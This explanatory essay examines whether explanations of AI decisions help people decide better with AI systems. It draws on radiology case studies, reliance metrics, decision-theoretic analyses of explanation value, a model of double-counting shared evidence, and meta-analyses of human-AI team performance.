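# Do people need to understand an AI system's decisions to solve problems well with it?

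## What does it mean to understand a machine's decision, and how is joint success measured?

People now solve many problems with the help of an AI system. A radiologist reads an x-ray and then looks at a program's analysis of the same image; a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default next to an application. Many of these systems are neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples, and nobody can follow the calculation behind an answer the way they could follow a colleague's argument. Explainable AI tries to address this by attaching reasons to the answers or by building models whose workings people can follow. Part of its appeal is practical, because someone who knows why a system gave an answer should be able to make better use of it. Whether that is true depends on what the person needs to understand and on what counts as better use.

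For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months watching radiologists work in a large American teaching hospital. One of them, Dr. D, was judging a boy's bone age, an estimate of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether a child who is growing slowly needs hormone injections. She compared the x-ray of his hand with the standard images in a textbook and put him between 8 and 9. The hospital's AI tool estimated close to 10. "Now I'm going to try to find why it said that," she said. She checked the same x-ray and textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her own reading because she thought the tool was overestimating.

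### Three things a person may understand

Dr. D wanted to know why the tool had arrived at its figure. One afternoon she and a colleague tried to guess which bones it relied on, but had no way to find out. She said they might disagree with the tool if it relied on the wrist.

Her verdict that the machine was overestimating instead concerns where the tool tends to err. To support it, she would have needed a record of how far off the tool had been for other boys of about this age. Published studies reported only that it matched radiologists' judgments of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases, which was little help in judging a single case. The boy's doctors wanted to know how mature his bones were, which was the problem to be solved. Another radiologist, Dr. R, sometimes felt that the tool's readings were too old or too young, and then wondered whose mistake it was.

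A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A radiologist might learn from experience that the tool reads a year high for small boys without knowing why. She might know that the result depended mainly on the wrist bones and still be unsure whether the wrist is misleading in this child.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the three objects technical names. The model decision boundary is the rule that takes each input to the model's answer, the task decision boundary takes each input to the right answer, and the model error is the set of inputs where the two differ. If each case is a point on a sheet of paper, the task boundary is a line separating the actual positives from the actual negatives. The model's boundary is a line slightly to one side of it, and the model's mistakes are the points between the two lines.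 When there are only two possible answers, knowing that the model's answer is wrong reveals the right one. In estimating bone age, however, learning that 10 is wrong still leaves 8, 9 and 11 as possibilities.

Experimenters test people's knowledge of the model, its errors and the problem in different ways. They test knowledge of the model by asking people to predict its output for a new case, or to work out how the output would change if some detail were different. How well people can predict outputs for new cases is called the model's simulatability. Experimenters test knowledge of the model's errors by observing when people follow it, and knowledge of the problem by scoring the final answers. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 32 papers with such experiments, know of no behavioural measure that falls outside these. They also point out that people want to understand different things. A patient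 cares mostly about the disease, while a rejected loan applicant may care more about the model, especially whether it made a mistake worth appealing.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, as the term is used here, is any information that comes with an AI answer and is meant to show why the system gave it. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a weight for its share in the answer. Methods differ in how they calculate these weights. For an image, the weights are shown as a heatmap. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the bone-age tool could have come with a heatmap, but the hospital had not installed it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a mammography system in Singapore that does show heatmaps, with a risk score for each region of interest.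 Explanations for text usually highlight words. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) marked the words in a beer review that counted most towards a verdict of "positive" or "negative".

Other explanations show similar past cases, often from the model's training data, and let the person judge how similar they are. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer, such as a slightly higher income that would have got the applicant the loan. Developers can also use a model simple enough to read, such as a short scoring sheet or a decision tree with a few branches. The explanation is then the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe what the model did.

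A language model can write reasons for a verdict it has been given. In one condition of the experiments in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the researchers told ChatGPT that a review was genuine, or that it was deceptive, and asked it to explain why in under 50 words. Such an explanation may contain a good argument, but it is no evidence of how a separate system reached its verdict. It lacks what researchers call faithfulness, the match between an explanation and whatever actually produced the answer. Readers may not notice this. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic.

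### Better than whom?

Joint performance is how well a person does on a task with the AI system. Whether it counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy, which many papers call complementary performance, means the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

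Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. People sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. This was a large augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was more accurate than the pair. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was well above what either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at choosing when to trust their own judgment, but the experiment did not test this.

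Augmentation is the sensible standard where law or safety forbids leaving the decision to a machine. Elsewhere, if the pair lacks synergy, it is unclear why the person should be involved. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), as in their earlier review, that the average experiment shows augmentation but not synergy.

### Following, trusting and deciding well

Joint performance can suffer from over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, or from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Error recovery is reaching the right answer although the AI gave a wrong one. It was uncommon in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the oesophagus, where 55 readings, about 5% of the total, ended in a correct diagnosis despite an incorrect AI suggestion. In 50 of them, the examiner had been right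 from the start and kept the diagnosis. In only five had the examiner also been wrong at first and then found the right answer.

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a common definition of "appropriate reliance" is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this judges people by hindsight. Suppose that on some type of case a tool is right nine times in ten and a doctor is right half the time. If she defers to the tool and it turns out to be wrong, the definition counts her as over-reliant, even though deferring was the better choice given what she knew. The definition can also suggest that people rely on the AI too much when they would do better by following it more. This is the case whenever a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone,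 yet researchers who go through the mistakes one by one often find that most came from accepting bad advice. Guo and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as following the AI, in cases of disagreement, more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They measure separately how well the person chooses which cases to follow it on, and call the loss from choosing badly discrimination loss.

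Questionnaires do not measure any of this. Trust is an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may greatly trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them, or distrust one that they have to use anyway. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-described reliance on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they took its advice (r = 0.425), leaving more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. How often people take advice also doesn't show whether they were right to take it. The feeling of understanding is similarly unreliable, because a smooth explanation can produce it without teaching anything. Even a test of understanding may measure the wrong thing, so experimenters who want to study decisions have to score the decisions themselves.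 Bansal and colleagues warn that whether people can guess a model's output is a misleading guide to how accurate they will be when they decide with its help.

### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with two possible answers each, a person and an AI are both right in 55, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 15, and both are wrong in 10. Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI scores 75. Someone who always picked the better of their two answers would score 90, missing only the 10 cases where both chose the same wrong option.

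The proportions are realistic. When Goh and colleagues had consultant radiologists read mammograms, the consultants' readings differed from the AI's in 319 instances. The AI was right in 174 and the consultant in 145.

Now suppose that the person keeps their answer whenever the AI agrees, follows the AI in 80% of the 20 cases where only the AI is right, and follows it in 60% of the 15 cases where only the person is right. The pair gets the 55 answers that both had right, 16 from the AI and 6 that the person kept, for a total of 77. This is synergy because the total is two points above the 75 that the AI would get alone.

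| | Follows the AI when only the AI is right (20 cases) | Follows the AI when only the person is right (15 cases) | Follows the AI across all 35 disagreements | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 71% | 77 |
| Explanation that makes the AI more persuasive | 95% | 75% | 86% | 77.75 |
| Explanation that helps tell right answers from wrong ones | 90% | 40% | 69% | 82 |

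The persuasive explanation raises both rates by 15 points. The person gains three cases where the AI was right and loses two and a quarter where they were right themselves, for a net gain of three-quarters of a case. More persuasion would eventually lower the score, since a person who always follows the AI scores 75, the same as the AI alone. The other explanation raises the first rate by only 10 points but lowers the second by 20, which adds five right answers. With it, the person follows the AI slightly less often overall, so a researcher who measured success by agreement would have wrongly chosen the persuasive explanation.

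So an explanation has to help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Raising agreement alone gained little here because the number of cases where only the AI was right (20) was close to the number where only the person was right (15). If those numbers were 40 and 5, the same 15-point rise in both rates would add more than five right answers without improving anyone's judgment. In experiments with an AI much stronger than its users, researchers can therefore report that explanations improve decisions when the explanations only made people more compliant, and compliance alone can't raise people's scores above the AI's own.

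Raees and Papangelis found that the studies they reviewed were split almost evenly between two ways of computing the rates. The older method counts every wrong AI answer that the person ends up sharing as over-reliance, including the 10 cases in which both were wrong from the start. By that count, the person in the first row over-relies in 19 of 25 cases, or 76%. The newer method leaves out those 10 cases because the AI changed nothing there, which gives 9 of 15, or 60%. It requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and it yields two figures. Relative AI reliance is the share of their own errors that people correct by switching to right advice (80% in the first row), and relative self-reliance is the share of their own right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong (40%).

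Real people also behave less neatly than the example suggests. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors in 1,300 readings after seeing the AI's output. But they also changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, including 33 where the AI had agreed with their initial diagnosis.

Experiments have found cases similar to the persuasive explanation in the second row. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with similar cases switched to correct advice more often than those who saw only feature-based ones. But they kept their own correct answers less often than participants who saw no explanation. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice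 from a language model that was right in 75% of the cases. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written reasons for each. The second group followed correct advice more often than the first (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%).

The fall in how often people overrode wrong advice is the less certain part of that result, because the differences between the experiment's four groups on wrong advice were too small to rule out chance. Written reasons alone led people to follow correct advice more often, but they overrode wrong advice about as often as before. Nothing in the data suggests that people got better at spotting bad advice. Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people agreed more often with an adviser that was right three times in four. Anyone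 who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%.

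## What could an explanation add in theory?

In the hypothetical hundred cases, the person without an explanation kept their own answer against the AI's ten times and was right six times and wrong four, so they beat the AI by two points. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that the same comparison determines the result in general, provided that the person never abandons an answer the AI agrees with. The pair beats the AI if these overrides are right more often than wrong. It beats the person alone if switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong, as they were in the example by 16 to 9. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the overrides need checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

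Campagner and colleagues looked at seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then decided. Three studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overrode it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suspect that a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts don't fit that explanation well, because clinicians in these four studies overrode the AI often. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, but switched in only 46 of the 284 where they had been wrong and the AI was right. In the other three studies without synergy, clinicians accepted the AI's correction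 between 34% and 41% of the time.

An explanation could help people by changing which of the AI's answers they override. To do that, it has to give them information they had not worked out from what they already had.

### The value of a piece of information

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as information and ask how much it could improve someone's decisions. In the terms they borrow from decision theory, the state is the fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, and the signal is whatever the decision-maker sees before choosing an action. A utility function scores each action in each possible state.

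Their running example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, while leaving the patient alone always scores a fixed ε between 0 and 1. This is crude, since missing a disease scores the same as sparing a healthy patient. The signal is the patient's data, such as a chest x-ray, plus a model's risk score and an explanation of that score. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy scores p on average, so the doctor should order one whenever p is greater than ε.

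Suppose ε is 0.5 and 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this should never order a biopsy, and will get an average utility of 0.5. Now suppose an x-ray sorts the patients into two equal groups, with disease in 70% of one and 10% of the other. The doctor should biopsy everyone in the first group, for an average of 0.7, and nobody in the second, for an average of 0.5. The overall average rises to 0.6. This gain of 0.1 is the x-ray's value of information, which is the best average utility anyone could reach with the signal minus the best anyone could reach without it.

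Information that never changes the decision has no value by this definition. If the two groups had disease rates of 45% and 35%, the doctor would still learn something about the patient from the x-ray, but she would not biopsy anyone in either group and would average 0.5 as before.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the doctor has the x-ray and the risk score, and a program computes a heatmap from them. Guo and colleagues prove that the heatmap cannot help an ideal reasoner, someone who knows how often each combination of signals occurs with the disease and always takes the best action.

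The heatmap has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the x-ray and the risk score. A reasoner who has the heatmap can ignore it, and so can do at least as well as one who doesn't. But the same x-ray and score always produce the same heatmap, so a reasoner without it could compute it, copy any strategy that uses it, and do just as well. Guo and colleagues get this result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which holds that processing a signal can never make it more valuable, whatever the decision. The argument also applies to the prediction, since an ideal reasoner with everything that went into the model would not need the risk score either.

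No real doctor is like this. Nobody knows how every possible x-ray relates to disease, which is why a hospital might want a model. A radiologist can also look straight at a faint fracture and miss it, and a heatmap that draws her eye to the spot will help her even though the x-ray already showed the fracture. Anyone who offers explanations is assuming that people don't use all the information available to them.

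Guo and colleagues describe a few ways an explanation can help. Someone who perceives the evidence imprecisely may find a list of important features easier to use than the raw data. Someone who understands the evidence but chooses erratically can compare the highlighted features with their own understanding of the problem, estimate how likely the model is to be right, and rely on it accordingly. But a person who knows nothing about the problem or the model's record can't judge either the prediction or the explanation, so they can benefit only from an explanation that directly contains information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

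The result also depends on the doctor having all the model's inputs. If the model used a blood test she hasn't seen, an explanation that mentions the test gives her new information, which could help even an ideal reasoner.

### Three values of an explanation

An ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation itself, so Guo and colleagues measure how much it could help everyone else. The *theoretic value* is how much better an ideal reasoner does when seeing all the features of each case than when knowing only the overall odds. For the biopsy example, they used chest x-rays and patient records from a hospital database, set ε at 0.5, and got about 0.12, or roughly a quarter more than the baseline. This is an upper limit on how much any explanation could help, whatever its design, so if it is close to zero, there is little point in designing explanations for that decision.

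People may already be using much of this information. The *human-complementary value* is what remains after subtracting what they already use. Guo and colleagues calculate it by comparing how well an ideal reasoner does with the features and how well it does with only the decisions that people make without the explanation. In the biopsy example the difference was again about 0.12, so the decisions had captured almost none of the information. But we can conclude little about real clinicians from this, because no doctor made the decisions. The researchers derived them from radiology reports with a fixed rule, and the "disease" was a heart problem that they inferred from blood tests.

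The *behavioural value* is the actual difference in average utility between people who see the explanation and people who don't, and it can be negative. Ideally, a randomised experiment would measure it, but the biopsy example has none. If doctors averaged 0.52 without an explanation and 0.55 with one, its behavioural value would be 0.03, a quarter of the 0.12 available.

Guo and colleagues calculated all three values for two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and on their own they did little better than if they had guessed from the overall odds. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the model's reasons.

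In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had not already captured. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure if applied beforehand. That may be so, but they already knew the results, and a forecast for a new experiment would be more convincing.

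All these calculations need cases where somebody knows the right answer. Dr. R, who wondered whose mistake it was when the bone-age tool's estimates seemed too high or too low, could not have supplied such cases. Similarly, in the biopsy example, a hospital that looked only at its biopsy results would never learn the condition of the patients it had not biopsied.

The calculated ceiling may also be too low. Every x-ray is different, so an ideal reasoner fitted to a database could memorise the answer to each one and score perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and calculate the ceiling for the groups. A radiologist who sees details that the grouping discards could in principle beat this "best possible" score. Guo and colleagues advise experimenters to show participants the same simplified signals, which solves the problem in the laboratory but not in a hospital.

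### Counting the same evidence twice

An ideal reasoner can't do worse with more information, but real people can, such as when they misjudge how much of it is new. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes a wrong diagnosis as confirmed because the AI agrees with it.

How much a doctor should count an AI's agreement depends on whether the two relied on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, using separate evidence, it rises to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same image, the probability is still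 6.5%. Treating the AI's flag as an independent second opinion in that case is called correlation neglect, and it would make the doctor far too confident that the patient is sick.

Amin and colleagues calculate the loss it causes when a person has to estimate a number, such as a bone age, where the loss is the square of the error. They measure the quality of each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so less scatter means higher precision. Prior knowledge has precision τ0, the person's own information τH, and the AI's answer τA. The person and the AI draw on a common pool of small pieces of evidence, or cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

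Someone who neglects the overlap averages the prior estimate, their own and the AI's, and weights each by its precision. The weights add up to T = τ0 + τH + τA. If the sources were independent, the average loss would be 1/T. But the errors in the shared cues affect both the person's estimate and the AI's, so the two tend to miss in the same direction. The average loss becomes

1/T + 2λτA/T²

where the second term is the penalty for overlap.

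In this example, τ0 = 1, τH = 4 and λ = 0.8. The person's loss when working alone is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. If each cue has a precision of 0.2, the person has 20 cues. The table compares three AI systems, each of which has four-fifths of its cues in common with the person.

| | τA = 1 | τA = 4 | τA = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's cues (already known to the person / new) | 4 / 1 | 16 / 4 | 20 / 5 |
| Loss of the person alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
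| Loss of the AI alone | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Loss of the person with AI, neglecting overlap | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Loss of an ideal user who knows how much overlaps | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.167 |
| Loss of an ideal user who knows which cues overlap | 0.192 | 0.172 | 0.167 |

With the weakest AI, T is 6 and the assisted loss is 0.167 + 0.044 = 0.211. The advice does harm because one new cue doesn't make up for counting four old ones twice. With τA = 4, the assisted loss is 0.190, which is lower than the 0.200 that the person or the AI would get alone. With τA = 5, the assisted loss falls to 0.180, but the AI alone gets 0.167, so the AI should decide.

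For these values of τ0, τH and λ, advice starts to help once τA passes 3, and the AI alone does better than the pair once τA passes about 4.36. In general, advice from even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence overlaps with the person's. Here, if the overlap were above 0.9, the pair could never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI was.

The example can't go beyond τA = 5. An AI can't share more cues with the person than the person has, so λ can be at most τH/τA, which is exactly 0.8 at τA = 5. There the AI has all 20 of the person's cues and five more, so even an ideal user can only match it. Between τA = 4.36 and 5, double-counting is the whole reason for leaving the decision to the AI, because the person still has some evidence that the AI lacks but wastes it by double-counting. At τA = 5 it is only part of the reason, because the person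 has nothing to add.

### Is it better to know the evidence or the reasoning?

The last two rows of the table show what the person would gain from knowing more about the AI. Someone who knows how much of the AI's evidence overlaps with their own can adjust the weights, which lowers the loss from 0.190 to 0.184 at τA = 4. They could learn the amount of overlap once and would not need explanations of individual answers.

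Someone who also knows which cues the AI used can subtract their own cues from the AI's average and recover exactly what is new to them, which lowers the loss further, to 0.172. Amin and colleagues don't calculate this case, but it follows from their model. This gain for an ideal user doesn't contradict the proof about heatmaps, because the person in this model doesn't have all the AI's inputs.

So knowing which evidence the AI used may matter more than knowing how it reasoned. Dr. D, for example, wondered whether the bone-age tool relied on the wrist. If it did, and she had too, the tool's agreement with her should have reassured her less.

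The model's assumptions favor this conclusion, though. Its AI combines cues perfectly, so an explanation has no reasoning errors to expose, but real systems do make such errors. If a tool had learned to estimate bone age partly from a label in the corner of the X-ray, a doctor would need to know how it was using the image, and a list of shared evidence might not show that. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise the AI is, but Dr. D did not know this.

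The person in the model also never learns, and still counts the shared evidence twice after a thousand cases. Amin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable AI will do better without the person, but this assumes that the double counting continues. They leave learning to future work, though it could matter a good deal. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis suggesting that the usual verdict on such teams is too pessimistic.

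The same researchers have since tested a version of the model on real decisions, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In this version, the person can be partly aware of the overlap and can give the AI too much or too little weight. The data came from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

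Double-counting was not the workers' main problem. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. Even if a worker who gave it so little weight ignored the overlap completely, the advice could do harm only if the overlap were above about 86%. The data rule out that the workers ignored the overlap completely, but don't show how much of it they noticed.

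These estimates are indirect because Kong and colleagues inferred the overlap from how closely the workers' stated confidence followed the AI's accuracy from question to question. This method would miss shared evidence that wasn't reflected in the workers' confidence. Overlap may also be much higher when a radiologist and a program read the same x-ray than when a worker and a chatbot answer a physics question. Kong and colleagues suggest applying their method to radiology but haven't yet done so.

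They also simulated what would happen if the workers weighed the advice better. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. This raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone.

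For Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, whereas the workers could read what Llama had written. Kong and colleagues think that judging Llama's reasoning helped the workers more than better-calibrated trust would have. If they are right, reading an AI's reasoning can help a lot when the AI is weak enough to make mistakes that people can see. Kong and colleagues didn't test this directly, which would require hiding Llama's text from some workers and showing them only its answer.

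## Do explanations improve joint decisions on average?

In dozens of other experiments, mostly with older and simpler systems, researchers have compared people who saw an AI's reasons with people who saw only its answer. The early results looked encouraging because people made better decisions with an AI's answer and explanation than they did alone.

Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all of these studies the AI would have done better without the person. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that scored 87% by itself. People who estimated house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with an AI whose own average error was $200,000. Gains like these may come only from people following the AI's advice.

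### An AI no better than its users

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Each participant classified either 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In trial runs, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The AI got 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

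About 100 online workers completed each version of each task. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, highlighted words for both answers, or a mixture that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. One group saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, in case the automatic highlights were poor. No program could write decent reasons for the LSAT answers, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each option. Workers learned after every item whether they were right. They earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

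On all three tasks, every group that had the AI's help beat both the AI alone and the unaided workers, but explanations didn't measurably improve the results further. On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. Hand-picked phrases did no better than automatic ones, although 70% of the workers who saw the hand-picked phrases on the beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

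The explanations did affect which answers people accepted. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, highlights or arguments that supported only the AI's answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, as they nearly did with the persuasive explanation in the hypothetical hundred cases.

The evidence about wrong advice is limited, though, because the AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT. The LSAT arguments were also bound to be persuasive, since the researcher had written a plausible case for every option, including the wrong ones. On the book reviews, by contrast, workers who saw highlights did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than workers who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing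 such obvious mistakes may have taught the workers to rely on the AI less.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues checked this with the LSAT data, using their own definition of over-reliance, which compares people with an ideal decision-maker.

The hundred cases illustrate Guo and colleagues' method. Without an explanation, the person follows the AI in 25 of the 35 disagreements and the pair scores 77. Someone who always chose the better answer would follow it in only 20 and score 90. Someone who had to follow the AI 25 times but could choose when would follow it in all 20 cases where only the AI is right and in five where it is wrong, and would score 85. The pair therefore loses five points because the person follows the AI too often, which they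 call reliance loss, and another eight because the person follows it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

On the LSAT questions, the workers followed the AI more often than they ideally should have, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss from either problem. Warning these workers to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little without also telling them when to do so.

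As with the x-rays, the ideal decision-maker in this calculation had in effect memorised the right answers. But Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to prevent this, and reached the same conclusions.

They also re-analysed an earlier experiment with fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far better than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers, so no explanation could have produced much synergy. Yet participants who saw the model's accuracy figure were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap. This is a little odd because the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people compared it with how sure they felt about each review.

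### More than a hundred experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results as different as accuracy on x-rays and errors in predicting house prices, they converted each one to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five percentage points. In the table, a positive g means synergy.

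| | Results | Pair compared with the better of person and AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

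On average, people did better with the AI than without it (g = 0.64), although there are signs that researchers published such successes more readily than failures. But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The director of the research centre that produced the review told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

That average depends heavily on what researchers chose to test. The AI was better than the person in two-thirds of the results, and in those results the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. If researchers had mostly tested AI systems weaker than their users, the average would probably have been positive.

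Results also differed between "deciding" tasks, which involve choosing between options or giving a number, and "creating" tasks, which involve open-ended work such as writing a summary. The average for creating is clearly higher than the average for deciding, but it is based on only 34 results and could still be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer.

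In one exception, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and corrected particular features before the AI made its assessment. The corrected AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The therapists could see the AI's analysis and correct it, whereas Bansal's workers could only accept or reject an answer.

The last two rows of the table show almost no difference between experiments with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide the work. The comparison only weakly supports that advice because it compares different experiments. One might have used explanations with beer reviews and another no explanations with x-rays. Sampling error could not account for almost 98% of the variation in the results,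 so an effect of explanations could easily go undetected.

### What explanations add to advice

A better test compares people who did the same task with the same AI, some with explanations and some without. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 such studies, all on classification tasks. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) People who had an AI with explanations did much better than people who had no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had the AI's advice without explanations (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores were spread out as they were on Bansal's beer reviews, the smaller difference would be about half a percentage point.

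Even this estimate may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or participants excluded afterwards. The gain from adding explanations to the AI's advice was 0.05 in the studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. According to Haag, an earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) had also found a small and non-significant gain.

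Most of these experiments seem to have found roughly the same small effect. Haag leans towards the view that the small average hides large benefits on some tasks and harm on others, and argues that an explanation has to suit the mental work a task requires. But the data offer only limited support for this view. When Haag left out the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons, the average barely moved and most of the unexplained variation disappeared, although dropping extreme results always makes the rest look more alike. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Weights or highlights for parts of the input added 0.11, similar cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals took away 0.02, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

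The average could more easily hide the effect Bansal and colleagues saw within a single task, where explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, which can be the same whether this happens or everyone ignores the explanations. Some of the groups without explanations saw the AI's confidence, as Bansal's did, so explanations may have had less to add.

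### Could the participants have known better?

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) challenges the conclusion researchers often draw from such results, that people use explanations badly. It argues that many experiments never gave people a fair chance to use them well.

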